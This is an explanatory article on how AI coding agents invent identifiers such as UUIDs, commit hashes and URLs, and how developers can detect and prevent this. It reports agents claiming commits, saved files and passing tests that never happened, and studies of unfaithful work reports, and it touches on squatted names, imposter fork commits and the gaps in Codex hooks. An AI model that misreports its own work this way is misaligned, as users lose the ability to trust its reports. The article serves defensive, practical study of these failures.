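The skill errors and the wrong repository owners had different causes. With skills, the user had typed the displayed name, and the agent altered it or assumed it matched the skill's identifier. For example, agents tended to drop "skill" from the start of a name, perhaps because the word appeared so often in the installation instructions that it looked like filler. So an agent can invent an identifier even when the prompt contains nearly all of the right one.

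Most of the companies the researchers contacted did not accept that the problem was a security flaw on their side. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ruled the report out of scope for their bug bounty programmes, though xAI's safety team later acknowledged it. Google filed a bug for its product team to assess, and the makers of Cline, another coding assistant, said they would consider warnings. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's skills, was considering whether to reserve the names most at risk.

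### Have criminals registered names that models invented?

Unit 42 reports several cases in which criminals registered a web domain that its two test models had already produced.

On March 8, 2026, the models generated 13 URLs on a nonexistent domain that resembled the one used by a national postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered it 23 days later, on March 31, and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected visitors' payment details. In the second case, the models produced a domain for a postal service's supposed app on February 18. A criminal registered it 51 days later, on April 10, and used it to offer a malicious Android app.

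Unit 42 concludes that the criminals, like the models, got these names from a language model's predictions. The evidence in the first case is a project folder among the fake marketplace's files, left by the AI coding assistant that the criminal used to build the site. The folder shows that the criminal used a model to write code, but not that the model suggested the domain.

People can easily think of such names themselves. Fraudsters have long added "app", "login" or "business" to a brand, and the models learned what web addresses look like from addresses that people chose. In one of Unit 42's own cases, a criminal registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on April 1, 2025. The models, one of which was not released until June 2025, produced the same name 11 months after the registration. Unit 42 treats this as further confirmation that such names are predictable. The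 case does support that, but it also shows that a criminal could choose such a name before Unit 42's models had produced it.

Unit 42 says it was monitoring about 250,000 unregistered domains, a figure that is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown. Fraudsters register imitations of well-known brands all the time, so they would probably register a few names on a list that long within weeks, even if no criminal had ever consulted a model. To show that models played a part, Unit 42 would need to compare its list with equally plausible names that the models had not produced. It also gives no evidence that any victim reached the fake sites through a model's answer.

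The cases show that a domain lookup can go out of date quickly. A developer who checked the marketplace address in mid-March would have found nothing, and an agent that requested it in April could have reached a criminal's site. Some of the URLs in Unit 42's test were already dangerous when the models wrote them. Its security systems flagged 13,229 of the 2.1 million, or about 0.6%, as malicious, mostly for spreading malware. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because Unit 42 designed its prompts to provoke mistakes.

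### Reports of commits, files and tests that don't exist

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did, often including a commit hash or the number of tests that passed. These summaries can also contain invented details.

Evdokimova (2026), in *“Commit created” — but it isn’t*, collected examples from users' bug reports on public issue trackers. Evdokimova is a product manager at Explyt and recommends the company's own coding agent in the article. Each example is one user's account, so the examples show that these failures occur, but not how often.

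In April 2026, a user reported that Codex, while reviewing code on GitHub, had announced a new commit and a follow-up pull request. The user searched every branch and found no commit with the hashes Codex gave. Codex also said it had created the pull request with a tool called `make_pr`, but the documentation for the review feature lists no such tool.

Explyt's article describes similar reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one from May 2026, the agent printed its commands as ordinary text, so the software around the model never ran them, and the commits, pushes and merges it described never happened. In another, from June, the agent quoted a note it had supposedly added to a file. The user discovered that the note had not been added when a later commit failed because there were no changes to save.

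Sometimes the agent does run a command, but the result wrongly indicates success. A Windows user reported that Claude Code said it had saved a file after a copy command failed without an error. In another case, GitHub Copilot ran the testing program CTest with a test name that matched nothing. CTest ran no tests and returned the same exit code as when all tests pass, and Copilot told the user that the tests had passed. The maintainers fixed the tool that Copilot had used to run CTest.

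An agent can also describe finished work as unfinished. One Codex user reported that the agent had committed some files correctly and then listed them as uncommitted in its final message.

Two studies of real coding sessions give an idea of how common misleading reports are, though neither counted invented hashes. Both drew on SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge whether agents had oversold their success. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions but only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study.

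In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) read 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This is compatible with Zhang's result, because Zhang counted only flagrant cases and those with serious consequences, while Yang and colleagues also counted small errors and overconfident explanations.

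Yang and colleagues also classified 339 other claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, the category that would include an invented commit. Another 21 (6.2%) misreported the result of a check, while 69.3% overstated what genuine work had achieved. These shares could differ among claims that nobody challenged, because users may notice some kinds of error more readily than others.

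Many of those overstatements involved a real identifier that pointed to the wrong thing. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed to GitHub and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request was tracking a branch in a contributor's own copy. Another agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, although the health check had shown an older commit. Searching for the commit would not have caught either mistake, because both commits existed.

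Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest.

### Conditions that make invention more likely

An agent is more likely to invent an identifier when it needs one and can't get it, and some ordinary features of coding tools create this situation.

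Lack of network access is the most obvious reason an agent may not catch a link it invented. Codex's cloud version has had access switched off by default, which protects the user's code but also stops the agent from checking whether a download link works. The agent can still write the link into a script, and the error will appear only when somebody runs the script elsewhere.

A shortened Git history causes a similar problem for commit hashes. To save time, software that sets up a coding environment can copy only the latest state of a project. In *Inability for codex to access GIT history*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that Codex can see only one commit and can no longer summarise a week's work. A second user confirms this and says that they fetched the full history during setup, but it was missing again once the agent started. Without that history, an agent can't look up the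 hash of the commit that introduced a bug. Neither user says that Codex invented a hash, but a question about last month's changes could lead it to do so.

Tool output can also get lost. Claude Code can run several commands at once, and when one fails, it may cancel the others and return empty results. yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects user reports that the model then sometimes wrote plausible output as if the commands had run. In one report it also made up an instruction from the user. Several users said the problem went away when they returned to Opus 4.7, which suggests that the missing output is not the only cause and that the model contributes too. These reports are also anecdotal, and yurukusa sells a handbook on the subject.

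Summaries are another weak point. A long session can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many agents replace the earlier part with a summary. If the summary includes "fixed the login bug and committed" but not the hash, the agent will have to look the hash up again or make one up. No study appears to have tested how often this happens. A summary can also be wrong. In August 2026, according to Explyt, a Codex user reported that an automatic summary had described a hardware test as passed. The agent had asked permission to run the test, but the user had never given it.

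Agents don't always tell the user when they hit an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. An omission like this makes an invented identifier harder to notice, though it is a separate problem. If an agent can't open the file that lists the company's customer UUIDs and doesn't say so, the developer has no reason to doubt the UUID in the finished code.

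## How can a developer tell that an identifier is invented?

A developer can check whether an identifier is well formed, whether it exists, and whether it is the right one. A program can check the form without consulting anything else, but models rarely get the form wrong. Somebody has to look the identifier up to find out whether it exists, then compare the result with the original request to find out whether it is the right one.

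### What a format check catches

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, publishes a rule for GitHub Actions that flags most outside plugins unless the reference ends in `@` and 40 hexadecimal digits. An invented commit hash of that length also passes the check.

The rule's documentation appears to include an invented identifier. It gives `docker/build-push-action@e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4` as a secure reference, but the part after the @ is the first 40 digits of the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. A real commit is extremely unlikely to have that hash, so the reference satisfies the rule but almost certainly points to no commit, whether a person or a model wrote it.

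Since August 2025, administrators on GitHub have been able to block workflows that use a plugin without a full commit hash. GitHub's announcement says the policy checks for a full hash, but doesn't mention checking where the commit comes from.

Format checks are still worth running because they are instant and need no network access. They catch a hash with a missing digit, a URL with a space in it, or a placeholder that somebody forgot to replace. They can also catch a wrong digit at the start of a version 4 UUID's third or fourth group. Only 1 in 64 random strings of 32 hexadecimal digits would pass both of these UUID tests, but UUIDs invented by a model that has learned the format pass nearly every time, as the one for Harbour Books does.

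A format check also misses most copying errors in which one digit replaces another. Only two of the 32 hex digits in a version 4 UUID are restricted, so a random substitution passes about 94% of the time. A strict version 4 check rejects valid version 7 UUIDs, so the developer needs to know which version the system issues.

### Looking up a URL

This command requests a URL, follows any redirects, and prints the final status code and address:

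`curl -sL -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code} %{url_effective}\n' 'URL'`

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| 200, same address | The server returned a page, which may or may not be the right one |
| 200, different address | The page has moved, or the site sends unknown addresses somewhere else, such as its home page |
| 404 or 410 | There is no page at this address now, or the server is hiding it from visitors without access |
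| 403 or 429 | The server refused the request, often because it came from a program |
| 000 | The request failed, perhaps because the domain doesn't exist or the developer's own network access is off |

Some sites return a 200 status code even for missing pages. The developer can test for this by requesting a meaningless address on the same site. If that also returns 200, the status code is not evidence that the original page exists.

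A developer can check a URL that returns a 403 or 429 by opening it in an ordinary browser. A 404 from GitHub may also need further checking, because GitHub returns 404 for private repositories that the visitor can't access.

Even when the page opens, the developer has to compare it with the request. For the parsing library, that means checking that the site belongs to the library's maintainers and that the file is version 2.4.1 for Linux. It is often easier to ignore the model's URL and follow the links from the library's entry in the package registry to the download.

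### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues built a tool called urlhealth that automates part of this. It first sends a HEAD request, which asks for the status code without the page, and sends a full request if the server refuses. PyPI's *urlhealth* page lists its four verdicts:

- `LIVE`: the server returned 200.
- `DEAD`: the server returned 404, but the Wayback Machine has a copy.
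- `LIKELY_HALLUCINATED`: the server returned 404 and the Wayback Machine has no copy.
- `UNKNOWN`: the server returned any other code, or the connection failed.

`LIVE` means only that the server returned something, so the page may still be the wrong one. In a container without network access, the tool reports every URL as `UNKNOWN`.

Rao and colleagues tested the tool on 435 questions from ExpertQA. Three models answered with links and could use urlhealth to check and replace them over several rounds. (Gemini did its checking in a separate step, because Google's interface did not allow search and an outside tool at the same time.)

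| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | `UNKNOWN` with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the rates in the third column leave out the `UNKNOWN` links. When the researchers opened 600 `UNKNOWN` links from these models' earlier answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, they would add 1 to 2 percentage points of dead links, more than any rate in that column.

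The size of GPT-5.1's improvement is also uncertain. A separate breakdown in the paper puts 2.4% of the model's URLs in the `DEAD` and `LIKELY_HALLUCINATED` categories, not 0.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is nearly twice the 8.5% the paper reports for the full set of ExpertQA answers. The model gave 11.1 URLs per question with the tool, compared with 46.4 in the full set, so some of the gain may come from listing fewer links.

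A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, did much worse in a preliminary test. It called urlhealth but then proposed the same rejected URLs again, and 48 invented URLs persisted through up to 14 rounds of correction. 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. A weak model may therefore need software that removes rejected links.

### Requesting unknown URLs safely

Looking up a URL sends a request to whoever controls the address. If the model invented the domain, that person could be a criminal who has registered it. The owner learns the developer's IP address and sees everything in the URL, including any customer name or access key. The page may also contain malware, or instructions that a coding agent mistakes for part of its task.

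Some addresses are dangerous to request even when no stranger is involved. On a badly designed site, requesting a link such as `/orders/18204/cancel` may cancel the order. An address can also point to a machine inside the company's network, which outsiders can't reach but the developer's computer can. A harmless-looking public URL can redirect to such a machine.

Developers can limit these risks in several ways:

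- Look up the domain's registration date before requesting the page, and be suspicious of a domain that is only a few weeks old.
- Remove access keys and personal data from the URL, and send no cookies or passwords.
- Make the request from an isolated container that can't reach the company's network, and check each redirect before following it.
- Set limits on time and file size, and don't open or run what comes back.
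- Give the agent only the status code, final address and page title, and treat the title as untrusted text.

A HEAD request returns less data, but the server still receives the URL. urlhealth also sends the Wayback Machine any URL that returns 404, so it is unsuitable for private links that contain secrets.

Installing a package is an especially risky way to check whether it exists, because installation can run the package's code. For Python, `https://pypi.org/pypi/NAME/json` returns the package's description and release dates without installing anything. For a repository, the command `gh repo view OWNER/NAME` in GitHub's command-line program returns similar information. In both cases, the developer should check who owns the project and how long it has existed, in case somebody is squatting on the name.

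### Looking up a commit

In a local copy of the repository, this command tests whether a commit exists:

`git cat-file -e 'HASH^{commit}'`

A developer can check a commit hash with `git cat-file -e HASH^{commit}`. According to Git's documentation, the `-e` option produces an exit status of zero if the object exists and is valid. The `^{commit}` suffix restricts the check to commits, because Git also uses hashes for files and folders. A similar command, `git rev-parse --verify HASH`, accepts any 40 hexadecimal digits, so it checks only the format unless `^{commit}` is added.

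A failure means this copy doesn't contain the commit. The copy may be out of date, or it may contain only recent history, as it does in some Codex environments. `git fetch` downloads new commits, and `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the missing older ones. If the commit is still absent after both, it is probably invented or belongs somewhere else.

The developer can then check whether the commit is on the intended branch:

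`git merge-base --is-ancestor HASH origin/main`

The exit status is 0 if the commit is on the branch, 1 if it isn't, and 128 if the commit or branch doesn't exist, according to *Git*, Adam's (2025) short guide to these commands. In one of the guide's examples, the same commit is on `origin/main` but not on `upstream/main`. This kind of check could have caught the agent that pushed to the wrong repository, because its commit would have been missing from the branch the pull request tracked.

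Without a local copy, the developer can ask GitHub directly:

`gh api repos/OWNER/REPO/commits/HASH`

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commits* lists the status codes that a request for a commit can return. A 200 response includes the commit's message, author, date and changed files. A 404 usually means that the repository doesn't exist or the user can't read it, and GitHub usually returns a 422 for a well-formed hash that matches no commit. The request also accepts branch and tag names, so a program should check that the `sha` in the response begins with the requested hash.

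A commit's message and changed files help show whether it's the right one. If the user asked for the commit that fixed a login bug and the hash points to one that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, the hash is real but belongs to the wrong commit.

### Commits that exist only in a fork

A 200 response from GitHub doesn't prove that a commit belongs to the repository in the request. Anyone can copy a public repository to their own account, which is called forking, and add commits to the copy. GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together, so it will return a fork's commit under the original repository's name.

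*What the fork*, by the software security company Chainguard, calls these "imposter commits" when they appear to come from the original project. GitHub's website shows a warning above a commit that isn't on any of the repository's branches, but Git and the API didn't when Chainguard wrote about the problem. In 2020, somebody used this behaviour to make what looked like GitHub's own source code appear in one of GitHub's repositories, under the name of its then chief executive, Nat Friedman. Some press reports speculated that hackers had broken into GitHub.

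Chainguard reported in September 2022 that GitHub Actions would run a fork's commit as if it came from the original project, even when an organisation allowed only trusted plugins. GitHub responded by changing its documentation. GitHub's *Secure use* now tells developers to verify that a hash comes from the plugin's own repository, not a fork.

Other tools have the same problem. In unicrons.cloud's *SHA Pinning Is Not Enough* (2026), a developer tried to install fork commits from the original project's URL with two Python package managers. pip installed one without a warning. Poetry rejected that commit but accepted one from another fork that had an open pull request to the original project. Opening a pull request requires no permission to change the project, so this is a weak barrier.

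Developers often write a version number in a comment beside a commit hash, such as `# v6.0.2`, but nothing checks that the two match. According to unicrons.cloud, which retells another article, attackers exploited this in March 2026 by placing that comment beside the hash of a malicious commit in a fork of `actions/checkout`, GitHub's plugin for fetching code.

A full hash that a model invents won't match a fork's commit by chance. The risky hashes are ones that an agent has recalled, or copied from an issue or web page that a stranger can edit. Short hashes are less safe because an attacker can generate commits until one begins with the right 7 digits. This takes about 268 million attempts on average, which a computer can make quickly. Chainguard notes that GitHub Actions no longer accepts shortened hashes for plugins.

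The simplest test for a fork commit is to make a fresh, complete clone of the original repository and run `git branch -r --contains HASH` and `git tag --contains HASH`. An ordinary clone includes the project's own branches and tags but not commits that exist only in forks. If both commands find nothing or return an error, the commit isn't part of the project's current history.

zizmor, a program that looks for security problems in GitHub Actions workflows, can do the test without a clone. It first checks whether the hash is the latest commit on any branch or the target of any tag. If not, it asks GitHub which branches and tags contain the commit, through the same undocumented service that GitHub's website uses. As a last resort, it compares the commit with every branch and tag in turn. If GitHub describes the commit as "identical" to a branch or "behind" it, the branch contains the commit.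 This can take thousands of requests in a large repository.

A commit that fails the test isn't necessarily malicious. ramimac.me's *Fork Commit Detector*, a web page that runs a similar check, notes that such a commit may come from an unmerged pull request, an abandoned branch or history that the project has since rewritten. The developer should find out where the commit came from before using it.

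If the request was for a particular release, the developer also has to check that the commit is the one the release's tag points to:

`git ls-remote --tags https://github.com/OWNER/REPO '2.4.1*'`

This prints a hash for each matching tag. If a tag has its own hash, separate from the commit's, Git also prints a second line ending in `^{}` with the commit hash. Maintainers can move a tag to another commit, so the result shows only where the tag points now.

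### Looking up a UUID

No public register of UUIDs exists, so only the system that issued a UUID can confirm it. For the customer in the test database, the query might be:

`SELECT id, name FROM customers WHERE id = '3f8a1c52-7b0e-4d96-a1f4-6c2e9b8d0357';`

If the database returns no rows, the UUID may not be in it, the developer's account may not be allowed to see the record, or the developer may be connected to the wrong database, for example the live one instead of the test one. If it returns a row, the name should be Harbour Books, because the UUID could belong to another customer.

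Searching by name is usually better:

`SELECT id, name FROM customers WHERE name = 'Harbour Books';`

This gives the developer the correct UUID without relying on the model's version. If two customers have the same name, the developer will need another detail, such as an address, to choose between them.

### Checking a checksum

To verify a checksum, the developer has to compute the file's hash and compare every digit with the value the publisher gives, because there is no general way to look up whether a checksum exists. The command to compute the hash is `sha256sum FILE` on Linux, `shasum -a 256 FILE` on a Mac or `Get-FileHash FILE` in Windows PowerShell.

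A developer must compare the model's hash with the publisher's hash for exactly the same file. PyPI's page for urlhealth 0.1.0 lists two downloads, a source archive whose SHA-256 hash starts with `162b3b83` and an installable package whose SHA-256 hash starts with `8681ea39`. A model could give a genuine hash for the wrong download. The page also lists a BLAKE2b-256 hash for each file. Both kinds of hash have 64 digits, so a developer can't tell them apart by length.

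A checksum from the model is wrong if it differs from the publisher's. If the hash computed from the downloaded file differs from the publisher's, the file may be damaged, altered or a different download, and the developer should not use it until they know why. A match is less reassuring if the file and the publisher's checksum come from the same website, because an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other.

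### Signals from the model itself

When a developer can't look up identifiers, for instance because the container has no network access, signals from the model can help them decide which ones to suspect most, though these signals can't confirm that an identifier is real.

Some services report the probability the model gave to each token. The probabilities should be close to 100% when the model copies a UUID from the prompt, and much lower when it has no information about the UUID. Several low probabilities in a row inside a UUID or hash are therefore a good reason to suspect that the model invented it.

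High probabilities are weaker evidence. A model may be almost certain of the next digit because it is reproducing a sample UUID from public documentation that is unrelated to the customer. It can also be nearly certain of a character in a string it is making up, as Irregular's password test showed. URLs are even harder to judge, because a model may confidently follow a naming convention that the site doesn't use. No published study appears to have tested token probabilities as a way to detect invented UUIDs or hashes.

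A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Damani and colleagues showed that training can make stated confidence more accurate, but they did not test this on identifiers. If a model says it is unsure, the developer should take that seriously, but the absence of a warning means little, since most of the inventions in *Refusing the Impossible* came without one.

A developer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Each attempt needs a new conversation and a temperature above zero, because otherwise the model may repeat its previous answer. If a model gives five different UUIDs for Harbour Books, at least four are wrong, and probably all five.

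There is some evidence that inconsistent answers reveal invented references. In a 2024 study by Agrawal and colleagues, as summarised by Rao and colleagues, models gave inconsistent author lists for invented references but accurate ones for real references. A developer could test a commit hash similarly by asking the model, in separate conversations, who wrote the commit and what it changed. This has the same weakness as other questions about memory, though, because a model may reproduce a hash correctly but be unable to answer questions about the commit.

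Agreement fails as a test when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors stayed as common, or became more common, as models grew larger. All four types of detection method it tested performed poorly on them, including methods that don't rely on agreement.

For a rough estimate, suppose a developer asks a model for 100 package names, and it gives 60 real names and 40 invented ones. Suppose also that when the prompt is repeated, the model always repeats the real names and repeats 43% of the invented ones every time, the share that Spracklen and colleagues found in their test of repeated prompts. About 77 names would then be consistent, and 17 of those, or 22%, would be invented. A consistency check would correctly flag the other 23 invented names.

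Comparing different models may work better. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that a detector caught repeated errors better when it also used a second model. Spracklen and colleagues found that models mostly invent different package names. A second model would therefore often give a different name. But Churilov found some names that all five tested models invented, so two models can still recommend the same nonexistent package.

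## How can software keep the model from having to write identifiers from memory?

If the model never has to write identifiers, developers don't have to detect invented ones. The most reliable methods use an ordinary program to supply the identifiers, while the least reliable still have the model write them, with an instruction to flag uncertainty. Most projects need several methods because no single one suits every kind of identifier.

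### Let a program produce the value

Code that needs a new UUID should call a generator, such as `uuid.uuid4()` in Python. Having the database generate the UUID is even better. In PostgreSQL, a column defined with `DEFAULT gen_random_uuid()` gets a new UUID whenever a program adds a record, so neither the agent nor the developer has to type one.

For a checksum, the agent can run `sha256sum parser.tar.gz > parser.sha256`, which writes the digits straight to a file so the model doesn't have to copy them. The software around an agent can likewise get commit hashes by running `git rev-parse HEAD` before and after a task and adding the result to the agent's summary. If the hash hasn't changed, the agent made no commit on that branch, even if it reported one.

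Package managers can supply the URLs and hashes of dependencies, the outside packages that a project uses. The command `npm install NAME@2.4.1` looks up that version in the npm registry and records its download address and hash in a lockfile, a list of the exact packages the project needs. Later, `npm ci` installs what the lockfile lists and stops if a download has a different hash. An agent should therefore change a lockfile only by running the package manager. Installing a package can run its code, but the option `--package-lock-only` updates the lockfile without installing anything.

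These programs give the correct output for whatever input they receive. If the model chose the wrong package, for example, npm will record that package's correct hash.

### Give the model short reference numbers

Some tasks need the model's judgement. If a support email mentions "the bookshop by the harbour", a database query may not find Harbour Books, but a model that can see the customer list probably will. The developer's code can number the customers in the prompt, keep the matching UUIDs in a table, and ask the model for the customer's number. If the model answers 17, the code looks up row 17 and uses the UUID stored there.

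Hale tested this translation in the sorting experiment with Claude Haiku. The model made 5 and 6 errors in two runs, about the same as with integers from the start and far fewer than with UUIDs. The larger Claude Opus 4 reached 100% accuracy with integers and 80% with UUIDs, though Hale doesn't give the number of runs.

Other evidence comes from developers' experience. Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) describes making the switch after models occasionally swapped two characters or confused two UUIDs. In *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the model turned `8dbe6430-8164-473a-abf5-333181908ab1` into a string ending in `333181908abf5`. The mistake fits Guo and colleagues' account of copying. After writing `ab` near the end, the model may have matched it to the `ab` in the previous group, `abf5`, and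 continued from there.

Reference numbers work for web sources too. In 2023, Feldman and colleagues added a random four-digit tag, such as "(source 3626)", to each sentence of the text they supplied, and asked models to include sources in their answers. All but one of the 244 answers cited at least one supplied tag. The researchers accepted any supplied tag, so the result doesn't show how often the models cited the right one. A program could store the URL for each tag and print it in place of the tag.

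The main remaining danger is that the model chooses the wrong record. If the software numbers 100 customers from 1 to 100, a slip from 17 to 71 selects another real customer. Random four-digit codes make slips easier to catch, since a wrong code has only about a 1% chance of belonging to another customer. The software can also require the model to give the customer's name with the number, and stop if the two don't match. It should keep the same numbering for a whole conversation, because otherwise a number from an earlier message may refer to a different customer.

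### Restrict the model to a list

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing anything outside a given pattern or list. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero and scales up the rest. The developer usually gives the rules as a JSON schema, which describes the fields an answer must contain. OpenAI offers this as Structured Outputs.

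Suppose a program asks for the UUID of a customer who doesn't appear in the prompt. This schema field requires a string in the form of a UUID:

`"customer_id": {"type": "string", "format": "uuid"}`

Without the schema, the model might have an 80% chance of writing `null`, which means "no value", and a 20% chance of writing an opening quotation mark. The schema rules out `null`, so the probability of the quotation mark rises to 100%. The software then allows only hexadecimal digits and hyphens in the right places, so the model has to invent a UUID, even though it would probably have left the value empty.

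A list gives it another way out:

`"customer": {"type": "string", "enum": ["1", "2", "3", "unknown"]}`

The numbers stand for real customers, and the model can choose "unknown" if none of them fits.

A pattern, like a format check, guarantees only that the identifier has the right form, while an up-to-date list guarantees that the customer exists. With either one, the model can still choose the wrong customer.

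OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values if the input is unrelated to it. Every field in a schema must be required, so the model can't leave out `customer_id`. A developer can give a UUID field `"type": ["string", "null"]`, which lets the model return `null`.

According to the guide, a schema can have up to 1,000 listed values, and a single list of more than 250 values can't exceed 15,000 characters. UUIDs have 36 characters, so only 416 of them fit, but the numbers 1 to 1,000 all fit because they take up fewer than 3,000 characters. If there are more customers than the list can hold, a program has to search the database first and offer the model a shortlist. If the search misses the right customer, the model's only correct answer is "unknown".

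When software restricts the model to a list of names, the first word the model writes can commit it to the wrong name. Lists of numbers largely avoid this problem. Suppose the allowed values are "Harbour Books", "Mill Lane Cycles" and "unknown", and a user asks about Harbour Bikes, which isn't a customer. The model may start with "Harbour" because that word is in the request. The software then allows only "Books" to follow, and the model can't go back and choose "unknown".

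*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks that required structured answers. Constraints raised the share of answers that fitted the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. The content often improved too. For example, two models that had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", wrote them as correct numbers under constraints.

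The constraints didn't help a model that had misunderstood the task. One request called for both a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B always produced only the search, which the schema allowed. Llama 3.2 1B produced both under one of the two constraint tools and received a full score, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." None of the tasks involved choosing from a list of customers or other identifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about that use.

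*The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the danger as "wrong answer, valid schema", and argues that a strict format can leave a small model no room to work through a problem. OpenAI's models fill in fields in the order the schema lists them, so a developer can put a `reason` field before `customer` to have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses.

### Use placeholders that stop the build

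A placeholder is safer than an invented identifier only if something forces a person or program to replace it. Nix, a package manager that requires a hash for the files it downloads, forces this replacement. A developer who doesn't know the hash writes `lib.fakeHash`, which stands for an all-zero hash. Nix downloads the file, finds that the hashes don't match, stops the build and prints the real hash, which the developer can copy into the project.

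An agent can use the fake hash whenever it adds a download or changes a version. This is safer than leaving the previous version's hash in place, because Nix may find the old file on the computer under that hash and use it instead of downloading the new one.

However, Nix reports the hash of whatever file it received. If the URL leads to the wrong file, or an attacker has replaced the right one, the developer will copy the bad file's hash and every later build will accept it. The method protects the project against changes after the first download, but somebody still has to compare the first hash with one from the publisher.

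Other projects can get a similar effect with an obvious placeholder, such as `REPLACE_CUSTOMER_ID`, and an automated check that rejects any code containing it. For URLs, a domain ending in `.invalid` works well because the internet's naming bodies have promised never to assign one, so every request fails. `https://example.com` is a poor choice because it opens a real page, so a link checker would accept it.

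### Require a lookup before use

A developer can often provide the identifier in the request, for example by writing "clone `kavishdevar/librepods`" instead of "clone librepods". The agent then doesn't have to find the owner, whose name has no connection to the project's. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* uses this repository as its main example. Codex also reads standing instructions from an `AGENTS.md` file, where a team can list its most-used slugs, package names and documentation addresses. The team has to keep the list current, because an agent will probably trust an outdated address there.

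When the developer doesn't know the identifier either, the agent needs a search or registry tool. Agents that searched for a repository's owner before cloning were right far more often than those that didn't, but some models rarely searched unless the wording of the request prompted them to. Building the lookup into the tool is safer. For example, a refund tool could take an order number and a customer's name, fetch the order, and stop if the names don't match.

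The lookup has to be exact. Rails, a framework for building websites, can refer to a record with a string such as `gid://moneymaker/Invoice/22`. Tarkhanov (2025) warns that if a model invents a reference ending in `22ecb3fd-5e25-462c-ad2b-cafed9435d16`, Rails takes the first run of digits and finds invoice 22, which may belong to a different user. About three quarters of random UUIDs would produce a number below 1,000 this way, so in a business with a few thousand invoices, most invented UUIDs would lead to a real invoice. The code should reject any reference that doesn't exactly match the expected form, and search only the records that the current user is allowed to see.

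An allowlist of domains limits which sites an invented URL can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of Codex's cloud version can start with an empty list or a preset list of sites that developers commonly download packages from. They can also restrict Codex to request types that normally only read data, so most requests containing an invented order number would change nothing. On a user's own computer, Codex's commands have no network access by default, and users who turn it on can allow or block individual domains.

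In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) reports using similar limits itself. Its staff's copies of Codex can reach expected sites freely but need approval for unfamiliar ones, and web searches return only pages from OpenAI's own cache. The article also describes rules that let Codex run certain harmless commands without asking, such as viewing a pull request on GitHub. A team could add its lookup commands to rules like these so that Codex can check identifiers without waiting for approval.

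A domain allowlist would block the imitation marketplace in Unit 42's report, but not a squatted repository or package. If the list includes `github.com`, Codex can reach every public repository there, including one that an attacker has just registered.

### Checks in Codex hooks and continuous integration

An agent can ignore an instruction to look something up, so some teams will want a program that enforces it. A hook is a script that Codex runs at a fixed point in its work. According to OpenAI's *Hooks* documentation, a `PreToolUse` hook receives a command or file edit before Codex carries it out. The hook can block it by exiting with code 2 and giving a reason. For example, a hook could block any `git clone` command whose repository slug isn't on the team's list.

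When Codex finishes a turn, a `Stop` hook runs and receives Codex's last message. The script could search Git for anything in the message that looks like a commit hash, and send Codex back to work if the commit doesn't exist. This might catch false reports like the one from April 2026, in which Codex announced a commit that the user couldn't find. To avoid an endless loop, the script needs to check a flag, also passed to the hook, that shows whether it has already sent Codex back.

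`PostToolUse` hooks can't prevent a bad edit because, according to OpenAI, they run after Codex has made it and can only tell the model about the problem. Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, recommends one of these hooks in an article on *Refusing the Impossible*. It looks up the packages that a file edit imports, and Vaughan claims that it blocks the edit if one is missing. The script also expects the edit in an environment variable, but Codex sends it through standard input. Even with that fixed, the script would reject many of Python's built-in modules because it treats every import as the name of a PyPI package.

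`PreToolUse` hooks have gaps too. OpenAI describes them as a guardrail rather than complete enforcement, because they catch only simple shell commands and Codex can often do the same thing with another tool. They don't cover web searches. Codex also skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed and approved it. The documentation lists asking the user for confirmation as unsupported, and if a hook tries to do this, Codex reports an error and runs the command anyway. A team should therefore test each hook by giving Codex a false identifier and checking that the hook stops it.

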